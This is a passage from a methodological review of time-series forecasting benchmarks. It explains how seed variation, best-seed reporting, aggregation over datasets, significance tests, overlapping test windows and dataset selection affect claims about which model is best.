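where s is the standard deviation between runs and t depends on n. For three seeds per model, t is 2.78, so the gap has to exceed 2.78 × 0.003 × 0.816, or about 0.0068.

| Seeds per model | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the wrong order (true gap 0.002) | 32% | 21% | 15% | 7% | 2% |
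| Observed gap needed at the 5% level | no test possible | 0.0068 | 0.0044 | 0.0028 | 0.0019 |

Even 20 seeds do not guarantee a significant result here, because the observed gap will often be smaller than the true one. An 80% chance of a significant result takes about 37 seeds per model. The two-model comparison at the end of the previous section would then need 2,368 final runs instead of 320. Detecting a true gap of 0.010 takes only about three seeds per model. It therefore makes sense to run a few seeds for every model and many more for the closest competitors. Researchers should fix the number in advance, because adding seeds until the result is significant produces too many false positives.

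Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the spread. If three runs have a standard deviation of 0.003, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 0.0016 to 0.019. With ten runs and the same sample standard deviation, the interval is 0.0021 to 0.0055. Dividing the squared deviations by n instead of n − 1 makes the standard deviation 18% smaller for three runs. Papers should state which divisor they used, and whether the number after "±" is the standard deviation or the standard error, which is smaller by a factor of √n.

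### Reporting the best seed

On average, the lowest of n errors is 0.003 cₙ below the mean, where cₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, as in the previous section. The gap is 0.0025 for three seeds, 0.0035 for five and 0.0046 for ten. If a paper reports the best of five seeds for its own model but the mean for an equally good baseline, its model will appear better by 0.0035 on average.

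Reporting the best seed for both models still favors the one whose results vary more. With five seeds each, a model with a standard deviation of 0.003 gains an average advantage of 0.0023 over an equally good model with a standard deviation of 0.001. Ridge regression gains nothing from picking the best seed because its results do not depend on the seed.

Choosing a seed by validation error is legitimate, since anyone who uses the model can do the same. The extra runs then count toward the tuning budget, so the other networks should get the same number. Averaging the forecasts from several seeds is also legitimate, but the result is an ensemble, which is a different model. If the true value is 10 and two runs forecast 8 and 12, each has a squared error of 4, while their average forecast has an error of 0. The mean of the individual errors describes a single trained network, so a paper should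 not compare it with the error of another model's ensemble.

### Using the same seeds for both models

Researchers often train both models with the same list of seeds and test the differences within each pair. If the two models' errors have correlation ρ across seeds, the average difference has a standard deviation of

0.003 √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

Pairing reduces the noise only if ρ is positive. It also requires a larger critical t, because the test estimates the spread from n differences instead of 2n runs. With three seeds and no correlation, pairing raises the required gap from 0.0068 to 0.0105. It lowers the required gap only when ρ is above about 0.58 with three seeds, or 0.14 with ten.

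A high correlation is plausible when the models differ in one small part and start from the same weights everywhere else. It is much less likely between DLinear and PatchTST, which use the random numbers for different weights. If both run with seed 123, they share perhaps only the order of the data.

### Deviations in recent results

Most published standard deviations across seeds are small. Moretti and colleagues report deviations over three seeds for 32 errors in their experiment on separate parameters for each series. Of these deviations, 25 are 0.003 or less. The other seven, all on Traffic or Solar, range from 0.005 to 0.017, including 0.014 for Crossformer on Traffic. On Solar, TimeMixer's error is 0.366 with separate parameters and 0.367 without, with a deviation of 0.017 in both cases, so these results don't show which version is better.

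A baseline can vary more across seeds than the new method does. *Time-o1* (2025) compares a new training loss with ordinary squared error over five seeds. On Weather at T = 192, the mean MSE is 0.216 (deviation 0.002) with the new loss and 0.240 (deviation 0.011) with squared error. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.010 to 0.038, so the improvement is well supported but its size is uncertain. Another table in the paper, apparently for the same models, lists single scores of 0.214 and 0.246, a gap one third larger than the gap between the five-seed means.

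Some claimed leads are no larger than typical seed variation. *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its new method, TimeFT, has the lowest average MSE on ETTm2 by 0.001 and on Electricity by 0.002. The main table gives no standard deviations, although an appendix covers different seeds. Each average combines four horizons, which reduces the noise. If the horizons varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.003, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.0015. If both methods varied that much, there would still be a 32% chance that single runs would reverse a true lead of 0.001.

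Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of a baseline's error, but it does not fix a weak baseline. Tian and colleagues report that TimeFT lowers PatchTST's error on ETTh1 at T = 96 from 0.403 to 0.376, far more than seed variation is likely to explain. But Nie and colleagues had already reported 0.375 for PatchTST itself, with a window only 16 steps longer.

The leading method can also change with the seed. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, 2026) compares seven ways of choosing among ten forecasting networks. "Holdout" validates each network on series it did not train on. "Repeated holdout" does this five times with different series and averages the results. The usual method validates on later values of the same series. The table gives each method's average rank across 11 datasets, based on the error of the networks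 it chose.

| Average rank (lower is better) | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Seed 789 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | **3.14** | 4.23 | **3.27** |
| Repeated holdout | 4.00 | **3.14** | 4.77 |
| Usual split by time | 4.91 | 4.64 | 5.09 |

Repeated holdout ranks first of the seven with seed 456 and sixth with seed 789. A paper that used only one of these seeds could have recommended or dismissed it, depending on the seed. The usual split ranks last or second to last with every seed, so its weakness is a more stable result.

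Cerqueira and colleagues say that they repeated the complete evaluation to test different initialisations, but it is less clear what the seeds changed. For the usual split, seeds 123 and 789 give identical errors to three decimal places on ten of the 11 datasets, which would be very unlikely if each seed had retrained the final networks from new weights. The seeds may mainly have changed which network each method selected. Researchers should report exactly which steps each seed affects.

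### The 918-run financial study

The strongest claim that seeds hardly matter comes from *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026). The study compares nine neural forecasters, including DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer and an LSTM, on hourly prices for four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four share indices. The models forecast 4 hours ahead from a 24-hour window and 24 hours ahead from a 96-hour window.

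Saidd gave each model five tuning trials per asset class and horizon, using one representative asset from each class, for 270 trials in all. Saidd then kept the chosen configurations fixed for every asset in the class. Training each model with three seeds on 12 assets at two horizons took another 648 runs.

ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had the lowest error in 18 of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon, with an average rank of 1.33. PatchTST was second, with an average rank of 2.00 and the lowest error in three combinations. N-HiTS, a feedforward network that works at several time resolutions, had the lowest error in the other three but came sixth overall. DLinear came fifth with only about 1,000 parameters.

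Saidd then divided the variation in the errors among architecture, seed and a remainder, once using the raw errors and once using errors standardised within each combination of asset and horizon.

| Share of variation | Raw errors | Standardised, all models | Standardised, without the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 99.90% | 48.32% | 68.33% |
| Seed | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Remainder | 0.09% | 51.64% | 31.66% |

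Saidd concludes from this that architecture matters far more than the seed and that three seeds are enough, but acknowledges that the 99.90% is largely an artefact of the LSTM's very high errors.

We can learn almost nothing about the closest competitors from such a share, because one bad model can produce it. Suppose that three models have average errors of 0.400, 0.401 and 0.900, each with a standard deviation of 0.003 over seeds. Architecture then explains 99.98% of the variation. Removing the third model lowers this to 2.7%, although the seed variation and the gap between the two good models stay the same.

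The row labelled "Seed" also leaves out the variation between runs of one model, because it measures only whether a given seed raises or lowers the errors of all the models together. Suppose model A scores 0.40 with the first seed and 0.42 with the second, while model B scores 0.42 and then 0.40. Both seeds average 0.41, so the seed's share is zero, and the 0.02 variation within each model is counted in the remainder.

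For bitcoin at the 4-hour horizon, other figures in the paper allow a rough estimate of the real variation between runs. Saidd reports an F-statistic of 873.9, the ratio of the variation between models to the variation between runs. Together with the models' average errors, this implies a typical standard deviation between runs of about 140 dollars. The two leading models, PatchTST and ModernTCN, differ by only 0.58 dollars, with errors of 731.05 and 731.63. Most of the variation between runs may come from the LSTM, so the estimate does not show that the leaders' order is due to luck. But it does show that a high share of variation explained by architecture, 99.75% in this setting, is compatible with noise far larger than the gap between the leaders.

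The 99.90% cannot be right as described, either. The paper presents it as a calculation on the raw errors of all assets together, but the LSTM's error alone ranges from 0.002 on the euro-dollar rate to 10,879 on bitcoin, which is far more variation than there is between the architectures' averages. Based on the published averages, architecture's share is no more than about 17%, or 27% after removing the average differences between assets and horizons. The 99.90% is close to the paper's figures for bitcoin alone, so it may come from a single asset.

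ModernTCN's 18 first places are better evidence of its lead than the variance shares, although results on related assets are not independent. But the lead may have little to do with finding patterns in prices. If prices follow a random walk, the MSE of repeating the latest price is proportional to (T + 1)/2, so its square root, the measure used here, should grow by a factor of √5, or 2.24, between T = 4 and T = 24. ModernTCN's error grows by a factor of 2.21 on bitcoin and 2.22 on both the euro-dollar rate and the Dow Jones index. The models also predict the direction of price changes correctly only 50.08% of the time. The best models are probably forecasting something close to the latest price, and the architecture effect may largely reflect how far the other models' forecasts are from it. The study does not include a last-value baseline, which would have tested this.

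### Varying the data and repeating the search

The financial study ran each search once, with one seed, and used one test period per asset. Its three final seeds therefore could not show whether another search would have chosen a different configuration, or whether the ranking would hold in another period. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier and colleagues argued that an ideal comparison would vary all of these. They found that the sample of data, the initial weights and the choice of hyperparameters all markedly affected benchmark results. Their work predates most of the forecasters discussed here and was not specifically about forecasting, but the argument applies here too.

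Suppose that the measured gap between two models varies with a standard deviation of 0.003 because of seeds, 0.004 because of tuning and 0.005 because of the data. If k runs share one search and one dataset, only the seed variation averages out:

√(0.004² + 0.005² + 0.003²/k)

If each run has its own search and sample of data, all three average out:

√((0.004² + 0.005² + 0.003²)/k)

With five runs, the standard deviation of the average gap is 0.0065 in the first case and 0.0032 in the second. With twenty runs, it is 0.0064 in the first and 0.0016 in the second. After a few seeds, varying the other sources of variation is therefore a better use of computing than adding seeds, provided those sources matter about this much. Bouthillier and colleagues also found that randomising more sources gave a better estimate with limited computing.

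Forecasting researchers cannot shuffle time steps between the training and test splits, but they can move the boundaries between the splits to several dates and repeat the comparison at each one. The training data will overlap and neighbouring periods will resemble each other, so five dates provide less information than five independent datasets.

Running the search five times for each model would raise the number of tuning runs in the earlier example from 2,560 to 12,800. A compromise that needs less compute is to repeat the search only on one or two datasets where the leading models are close. If the repeated searches produce different winners, the original ranking is unreliable, no matter how many final seeds support it.

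### Runs that fail

Sometimes training diverges, meaning that the error grows without limit or settles at a very high value. Suppose five runs have errors of 0.400, 0.401, 0.402, 0.403 and 2.000. Their mean is 0.721, which is far from every run. Their median is 0.402, and the mean without the bad run is 0.4015, but neither figure shows that one run in five failed. A paper should give the mean, the median and the number of failures. If a failed run produces no number, the median can still be computed by ranking that run as the worst.

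It is easy to miss that a model is unstable when running only a few seeds. If one run in five fails on average, three runs will have no failures 51% of the time, and ten runs will have none 11% of the time. Even ten runs without a failure are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

Researchers should define a failed run before they look at the test errors, for example as one with a higher validation error than the last-value forecast. They may restart failed runs if a user would do the same, but they should apply the same rule to every model and include the restarts in the computing time.

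On bitcoin at the 4-hour horizon, the average error of Saidd's LSTM is 11 times ModernTCN's. Even if all the variation between runs came from the LSTM, its standard deviation would be only about 420 dollars around an average error of 8,030. All three seeds therefore failed by similar amounts, which suggests a problem with the set-up rather than an unlucky seed. On the euro-dollar rate, the LSTM's error is only 18% above ModernTCN's. The LSTM may have failed on bitcoin because the price moved beyond its range in the training data, which an LSTM without window normalisation would handle badly.

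Saidd rightly keeps these results in the tables and attributes them to convergence failures. But it also concludes that recurrent networks are not competitive for this kind of forecasting. Five tuning trials and three similar failures are weak evidence for that, because a different learning rate or normalisation might have fixed the problem.

### A reporting form

The form below reports invented results for one model on one dataset at one horizon. The interval is the mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where t is 2.78 for five runs.

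| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of seeds and what they change | Five; initial weights, data order and dropout |
| Test MSE for every seed | 0.404, 0.409, 0.406, 0.411, 0.405 |
| Mean, median and standard deviation (n − 1) | 0.407, 0.406, 0.0029 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 0.4034 to 0.4106 |
| Failed runs, and the definition of failure | None; validation error above the last-value forecast's |
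| Tuning | One search of 40 trials, not repeated |
| Test periods | One |

Suppose ridge regression has an MSE of 0.410 on the same test windows. The network's MSE is lower by 0.006 with its best seed and by 0.003 on average, but the interval includes 0.410, so five runs are not enough to establish that the network is better on average. The interval also reflects only variation between seeds, since the example has a single tuning search and a single test period.

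## Combining results over datasets and testing the differences

A comparison on 14 datasets at four horizons gives each model 56 errors. To compare models overall, papers usually report an average error, a count of wins, an average rank or an average relative error. The choice among these can change which model comes first.

### One set of errors, several winners

The best illustration is the 14-dataset study by Brigato and colleagues. The 2026 journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, covers eight models. The 2025 preprint, which supplies the figures below, covers five: DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer (a Transformer with attention both between patches and between series). Seven of the datasets are standard, and the other seven are larger and include brain recordings, air quality and pedestrian counts. Brigato and colleagues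 gave each hyperparameter search 40 trials, stopped unpromising trials early, and trained each selected configuration with three seeds.

The table shows six ways to combine their mean squared errors, which are averaged over seeds and horizons. The first and fourth rows are figures they reported, and the others are calculated from their results.

| | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer |
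|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average MSE | 0.80 | 0.74 | **0.57** | 2,408 | 0.71 |
| Average MSE without MotorImagery | 0.51 | 0.50 | **0.48** | 2,593 | 0.49 |
| Datasets won | **3** | **3** | 2 | **3** | **3** |
| Average rank | 3.21 | **2.93** | **2.93** | 3.00 | **2.93** |
| Average rank, ETT datasets merged | 3.36 | 3.09 | 2.82 | 3.00 | **2.73** |
| Relative MSE (DLinear = 1) | 1.00 | 0.99 | **0.93** | 2.05 | 1.13 |

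(The preprint's main table repeats TimeMixer's ETTm2 error in the Electricity row. The calculations here use the 0.156 from its appendix.)

Average error gives the most weight to the datasets with the largest errors. On MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings, the models' errors range from 1.69 to 4.59, while on BenzeneConcentration most are about 0.01. A 10% improvement on MotorImagery therefore changes the average far more than a perfect forecast on BenzeneConcentration. iTransformer's large lead comes almost entirely from MotorImagery. Its average error is 0.57 against TimeXer's 0.71 with that dataset included, and 0.48 against 0.49 without it.

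A single failed run can also distort an average. On Exchange-Rate at T = 336, TimeMixer's training diverged, and its mean error over three seeds was 134,815, although its best run scored 1.58. This one setting raises its average over all 14 datasets to 2,408. A user would want to know about the failure, but the average hides that TimeMixer did about as well as the other models elsewhere.

**Counting wins** avoids both problems but ignores the size of each win and all results below first place. iTransformer, for example, has the lowest average error but the fewest wins.

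**Average rank** uses the full ordering of the models on each dataset. The best model gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on, and each model's ranks are averaged over the datasets. TimeMixer's divergence counts the same as any other last place, and the average ranks of all five models are within 0.3 of one another. Ranks still don't reflect margins, so a lead of 0.1% counts as much as a lead of 50%.

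**Relative error** divides a model's error on each dataset by a reference model's error, which gives each dataset's percentage change the same weight. The ratios need a geometric mean:

relative error = exp( (1/N) Σ ln(eᵢ / bᵢ) )

where eᵢ and bᵢ are the errors of the model and the reference on dataset i, and N is the number of datasets. An ordinary mean gives contradictory answers. Suppose A has errors of 0.1 and 0.4 on two datasets and B has 0.2 on both. The ratios of A to B are 0.5 and 2, with a mean of 1.25, so A looks 25% worse than B. The ratios of B to A are 2 and 0.5, so B also looks 25% worse than A. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

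Relative error is sensitive to datasets where every error is tiny. On BenzeneConcentration at T = 96, TimeXer's mean error was 0.329, while its best run scored 0.012. This result barely affects TimeXer's average error, but it moves TimeXer from 2% better than DLinear to 13% worse on relative error. When Brigato and colleagues repeated some of their searches, this was one of the few cases where the results were not stable.

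### Four ETT datasets from two transformers

ETTh1 and ETTm1 are hourly and 15-minute records of the same electrical transformer, and ETTh2 and ETTm2 cover a second one. A table that lists all four therefore counts each transformer twice, and the two transformers are themselves closely related sources of data.

PatchTST does well on these four datasets and has the lowest error on two of them. Averaging the errors across the four and counting them as one dataset moves PatchTST from joint first to fourth by average rank and puts TimeXer alone in first place.

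Papers introducing new models have sometimes merged related datasets and sometimes counted them separately. iTransformer had the lowest MSE in 33.3% of the original settings. Its paper also reported averages over the four horizons and over the four ETT datasets, and Brigato and colleagues calculate that this averaging raised its share of wins to 71.4%. TimeXer won on six of seven datasets in its own paper, which counted the four ETT datasets separately. Merging related datasets is the better default because it comes closer to counting independent pieces of evidence, but researchers should decide whether to merge before they know which model it helps.

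### Leaving out one horizon

Brigato and colleagues also averaged the errors on six datasets (the four ETT sets, Weather and Exchange-Rate), leaving out one horizon at a time. They excluded TimeMixer from this comparison.

| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | **0.435** | 0.437 |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | **0.417** | 0.418 |
| 336 | **0.335** | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
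| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | **0.318** |

Three different models win, and DLinear goes from last to first when T = 336 is left out. Brigato and colleagues take this as evidence that claims about the best model are fragile.

Most of the fragility comes from one dataset, Exchange-Rate. DLinear's error on it is 2.21 at T = 336, about four times its error at T = 720 and 23 times its error at T = 96. The plain linear model of 2022 scored 0.301 at T = 336. Even DLinear's best seed scored 2.17, so the search probably chose a bad configuration. The other three models also have unusually high errors there, from 0.89 to 1.15.

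Without Exchange-Rate, PatchTST has the lowest average error on the remaining five datasets, whichever horizon is left out. The experiment is therefore good evidence against averaging raw errors when one dataset has a few extreme values, but weaker evidence that the models' ranking depends on the horizon.

### A Friedman test of iPatch

Brigato and colleagues built a model called iPatch to show how a new model can appear to be the best. It combines iTransformer and PatchTST by dividing each series' window into cycles, then applying attention first between series and then between cycles. Of the six models, iPatch had the best average rank and the second-lowest average MSE, 0.604, which many papers would present as a new state of the art.

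They then used a Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. If k models are equally good, each should have an average rank near (k + 1)/2. With N datasets and an average rank Rⱼ for model j, the statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × Σⱼ (Rⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

Here k = 6 and N = 14, so the expected rank is 3.5 and the factor in front of the sum is 4.

| | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer | iPatch |
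|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 3.71 | 3.50 | 3.71 | 3.57 | 3.43 | 3.07 |
| Squared distance from 3.5 | 0.046 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.184 |

The squared distances add up to 0.286, and multiplying by four gives a statistic of 1.14. The statistic would be 70 if the models finished in the same order on every dataset. If the models were equally good, it would average 5, exceed 11.07 only 5% of the time, and be 1.14 or more 95% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.95, and iPatch's first place is no evidence that it is better.

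### Eleven wins out of fourteen

Brigato and colleagues report one positive result, that iPatch had a lower error than iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets. They conclude from a sign test (p = 0.05) that iPatch is significantly better.

The sign test treats each dataset as a coin toss. If the two models are equally good, the probability of at least 11 wins in 14 is

(364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 470 / 16,384 ≈ 0.029

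The four numbers in the first bracket are the numbers of ways to get 11, 12, 13 and 14 wins. The result is the one-sided p-value, which is appropriate only if the researchers decided in advance to test only for an improvement. The two-sided p-value also includes results at least as extreme in iTransformer's favour, which doubles the p-value to 0.057. iPatch would have needed 12 wins, not 11, to meet the usual two-sided 5% threshold.

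The mistake may come from the published tables. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006), the standard reference for these tests in machine learning, lists 11 wins out of 14 as significant at the two-sided 5% level. That threshold matches the normal approximation, 7 + 1.96 × √14/2 ≈ 10.7 wins, which is slightly too lenient for so few datasets.

Brigato and colleagues also tested every pair of models. Six models form 15 pairs, and with 15 tests at the 5% level, some pair will often look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so the p-value for iPatch against iTransformer becomes 15 × 0.057, or 0.86. iPatch would have needed 13 wins to pass this correction. The uncorrected two-sided p-value is also above 0.05, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level even without the correction. The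 correction is arguably too harsh for this pair, which was the natural one to test because iPatch was designed as an improvement on iTransformer.

iPatch beat iTransformer on all four ETT datasets, by 0.1% to 1.5%. If these four count as one dataset, iPatch's record becomes eight wins out of 11, with a two-sided p-value of 0.23.

Demšar generally prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of the differences. It ranks the differences by absolute size, smallest first, and adds up the ranks of the wins and losses separately. With 14 datasets, the result is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less. Demšar's worked example compares two versions of a decision tree, one of which wins on 11 of 14 datasets if the two ties are split evenly. The rank sums are 93 and 12, which is clearly significant, because most of the losses were small.

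iPatch has the same number of wins but larger losses. Its error on MotorImagery is 2.13, compared with 1.69 for iTransformer, and it also loses clearly on Electricity. The ranks of its three losses add up to at least 23, so this test does not find a significant improvement either. iPatch may still be slightly better than iTransformer on most datasets, but these results do not establish it.

### When other models affect a pairwise comparison

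After a significant Friedman test, researchers often compare pairs of models by their average ranks, usually with the Nemenyi test. With six models and 14 datasets, two models' average ranks must differ by about 2.0 for the test to count them as different. iPatch leads the lowest-ranked models by 0.64.

An average rank depends on every model in the table, so adding or removing a third model can change the result for the first two. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, describe how this could favour a new model. Suppose a new model and an old one each win seven of 14 datasets, so both have an average rank of 1.5. The researchers then add two weaker variants of the new model, which always finish just behind it:

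| | New model | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks when the new model wins | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ranks when the old model wins | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Average rank | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The old model now trails by a full rank, although its errors have not changed. This could easily happen in forecasting papers, which often list several variants of the new model.

Adding other models to a comparison can also hide a real difference between two models. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues with 20 datasets, a sign test detected the difference between two models 94% of the time. When they added three models whose performance was far from that of both, the average-rank test detected the difference less than 5% of the time. They recommend a sign or Wilcoxon test for each pair, with a correction for the number of pairs, because these tests use only the results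 of the two models being compared.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Fourteen datasets are enough to detect only large and consistent differences, so the Friedman test does not establish that all six models are equally good. Suppose one model is better than another on 70% of the datasets a user might meet. A sign test on 14 datasets needs 12 wins for a significant result, and this model would get that many only 16% of the time. Detecting its advantage 80% of the time would take about 50 datasets. When Demšar's own tests don't settle a comparison, he concludes only that the data are insufficient.

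Showing that two models are about equally good requires an equivalence test:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin that would not matter in practice, for example a 2% difference in error.
2. Calculate the average percentage difference over the datasets, with a 90% confidence interval.
3. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the models are equivalent at the 5% level. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the margin.)

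For example, if the average difference over 14 datasets is 0.5% with a standard deviation of 3%, the interval is

0.5 ± 1.77 × 3/√14 = −0.9% to 1.9%

This is inside the 2% margin. If the standard deviation were 6%, the interval would be −2.3% to 3.3%, which would show neither a difference nor equivalence.

The preprint's results are much less precise than either example. Applying the same method to the logarithms of the error ratios gives an interval for PatchTST's error from 4% lower to 20% higher than iTransformer's. The interval is only approximate, because two datasets, MotorImagery and BeijingAir, produce most of the spread. On the other 12, it runs from 3.3% lower to 0.1% higher. That would be good evidence that the two models are within 5% of each other on such data if someone had chosen those 12 datasets beforehand, but not if the other two are dropped after seeing the results.

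The "no champions" conclusion is therefore a sound criticism of papers that claim a general winner, but the choice of model can still matter on a given dataset. On MotorImagery, for example, PatchTST's error is more than twice iTransformer's.

The same caution applies to advice on choosing a model for a particular kind of data. Earlier benchmark studies recommended Transformers for series with clear patterns and linear models for series without them. Brigato and colleagues dispute this because at T = 96 PatchTST beat DLinear both on PedestrianCounts, which has a clear daily cycle, and on Exchange-Rate, which does not. But PatchTST led by 8% on PedestrianCounts and only 1% on Exchange-Rate, so its lead was larger on the kind of series for which Transformers had been recommended. Two datasets are too few to settle whether the earlier advice is right.

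### Overlapping test windows

Some questions, such as whether PatchTST forecasts Traffic better than DLinear does, concern a single dataset. The Traffic test split contains thousands of forecast windows, but they overlap heavily. At T = 96, two windows that start an hour apart share 95 of their 96 target values.

The effect on a significance test is large. Let d be the difference between two models' errors on one window. Suppose that the differences at individual hours are independent and do not depend on which window the forecast came from. Two windows that start k hours apart then share T − k target hours, so their values of d have a correlation of 1 − k/T. The variance of the average of d over N windows is larger than it would be for independent windows by a factor of about

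1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/T) = T, with k running from 1 to T − 1

The 2,785 test windows of ETTh1 at T = 96 therefore carry about as much information as 2,785/96, or 29, independent windows. If the average difference is 0.004 and the standard deviation of d is 0.04, a naive t-test gives a t-statistic of 5.3, which would be highly significant. Correcting for the overlap divides it by √96, to 0.54, which is not significant. Real forecast errors also tend to persist from one day to the next, so the effective number of independent windows is probably even lower.

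The standard correction comes from econometrics. Diebold and Mariano (1994), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed a test of whether two forecasts have the same expected loss. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic. It has the form

DM = d̄ / √(V/N), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_(T−1))

where d̄ is the average difference, γ₀ is the variance of d, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k windows apart. For large samples, DM is roughly standard normal if the two forecasts are equally accurate, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

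V is hard to estimate at long horizons. At T = 720 on ETTh1, the sum contains 719 covariances, and the test period is only four times as long as the horizon. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the estimate of V is often negative in small samples, so the test cannot be calculated. Some estimators guarantee a positive value, for example by giving less weight to the covariances at longer lags, but they still have the same limited data to work with.

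Block resampling is an alternative that avoids estimating each covariance. A researcher cuts the sequence of differences into blocks at least as long as the horizon, draws blocks at random with replacement until they fill a test period of the original length, and calculates the average difference. Repeating the draw and the calculation several thousand times gives a range of plausible averages. Each block should include both models' errors on all the series for the same period, because a heatwave or a public holiday affects many series at once.

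Resampling has the same limit. With 30-day blocks, the four-month ETTh1 test period contains only four blocks, which can produce just 35 different combinations. At T = 720, no statistical method can reliably rank close competitors from this test period. A longer test period or more datasets would help much more.

Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, stresses that the Diebold–Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models. Even if the test is valid, a significant lead for PatchTST over DLinear would therefore be evidence only about two trained configurations in one test period, and would not show that attention improves forecasting.

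### Choosing the datasets

All these tests assume that nobody chose the datasets because of their results. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much this choice can improve a method's rank. They ran 13 forecasting methods, seven classical and six neural, on a pool of benchmark datasets, then looked for the selection of datasets that made each method rank highest.

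Depending on which datasets were chosen, seven of the 13 methods could come first with three datasets, and six (46%) could with four. Ten (77%) could finish in the top three with four datasets, and the same number could with six. Going from three datasets to six reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

Some methods gained more than others from selecting datasets. Informer and TCN, a convolutional network, each ranked between 1st and 13th depending on the dataset. Informer could come first with up to five chosen datasets, and TCN with up to six. Exponential smoothing, a classical method, tied with the neural network N-HiTS for the best median rank and had more consistent results.

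These percentages describe the worst case. There are 715 ways to choose four of the 13 datasets, and a method counts as a possible winner if it ranks first in just one of them. The study does not measure how often researchers choose datasets to favor a method, or how often a choice made in good faith would mislead them. Its longest horizon is 48 steps, and it includes neither DLinear nor PatchTST, so the exact figures may not apply to long-horizon forecasting.

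The problem itself does carry over. In the preprint by Brigato and colleagues, each of the five models has the best average rank on some set of four datasets. DLinear, which has the worst average rank overall, comes first on ETTm2, Electricity, AustraliaRainfall and KDDCup2018. All four would be plausible choices for a forecasting paper.

Researchers can prevent this by fixing the list of datasets before running the new model, or by using every dataset in an existing benchmark. If they leave one out, they should give a reason that does not depend on the results, as Nie and colleagues did for Exchange-Rate.

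### Whether a lower average error is worth having

A more basic objection is that researchers are testing the wrong quantity. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) ask in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, "When a model reduces MSE by 0.003, what has truly improved?" They argue that competition over such differences rewards specialisation in a few benchmark datasets, and that people use forecasts for purposes that average error does not measure.

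The size of the improvement supports their point. Lowering the MSE from 0.400 to 0.397 reduces the typical error from 0.6325 to 0.6301 standard deviations. For a temperature series with a standard deviation of 10 °C, that reduction is about 0.02 °C. Few decisions could depend on a difference that small, even if thousands of test windows made it statistically significant.

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto want evaluation to cover structural coherence and relevance to decisions as well as accuracy. A forecast is structurally coherent if it preserves the trend and seasonal pattern and copes with lasting changes in the series. Relevance to decisions matters, for example, when running short costs more than having too much. They also want researchers to report errors window by window. In their example, DLinear's best, typical and worst windows for oil temperature in ETTm2 look very different when plotted,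 but a results table reduces them to one number.

Reporting the error for each test window is the easiest of these proposals to adopt. A plot of error over time would have shown that the last 113 test windows determined whether PatchTST or FEDformer ranked higher on ETTh2.

The case for structural coherence is weaker. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue that a forecast that smooths over isolated outliers may be more useful, despite its higher error, than one that follows them. This is plausible for someone who wants to know the trend, but the paper does not test it with real decisions. A measure of structure can also reward bad forecasts. If a forecast of a sine wave has the right shape but runs a quarter of a cycle late, its seasonal pattern looks perfect, yet its MSE is twice that of a flat line at the mean.

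When the user knows what forecast errors cost, measuring that cost directly is usually better. If each unit of electricity a supplier is short costs nine times as much as each unit left over, the cheapest forecast is the level that demand stays below 90% of the time, not the average demand. A model with a slightly higher MSE could easily do better on cost. The Diebold–Mariano test works with such costs as well as with squared errors, so the supplier can test whether one model would have saved money over the test period.

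## Benchmark suites and the arrival of pretrained forecasters

A benchmark suite sets the splits, horizons, error measures and sometimes the tuning for many datasets, so that researchers do not have to choose them for each paper. TFB and BasicTS+ (2023) compare models trained separately on each dataset. Three newer suites focus on pretrained forecasters, which learn from many datasets in advance. The first, *GIFT-Eval*, appeared in 2024. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) added many tasks with covariates, and TIME (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) consists of datasets that earlier suites had rarely or never used.

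### What each suite fixes

BasicTS+ is the smallest of the five, with 20 datasets and 40 tasks by Shchur and colleagues' count. The table compares the other four.

| | TFB | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 25 multivariate datasets and 8,068 single series | 23 datasets, 97 tasks | 96 datasets, 100 tasks | 50 datasets, 98 tasks |
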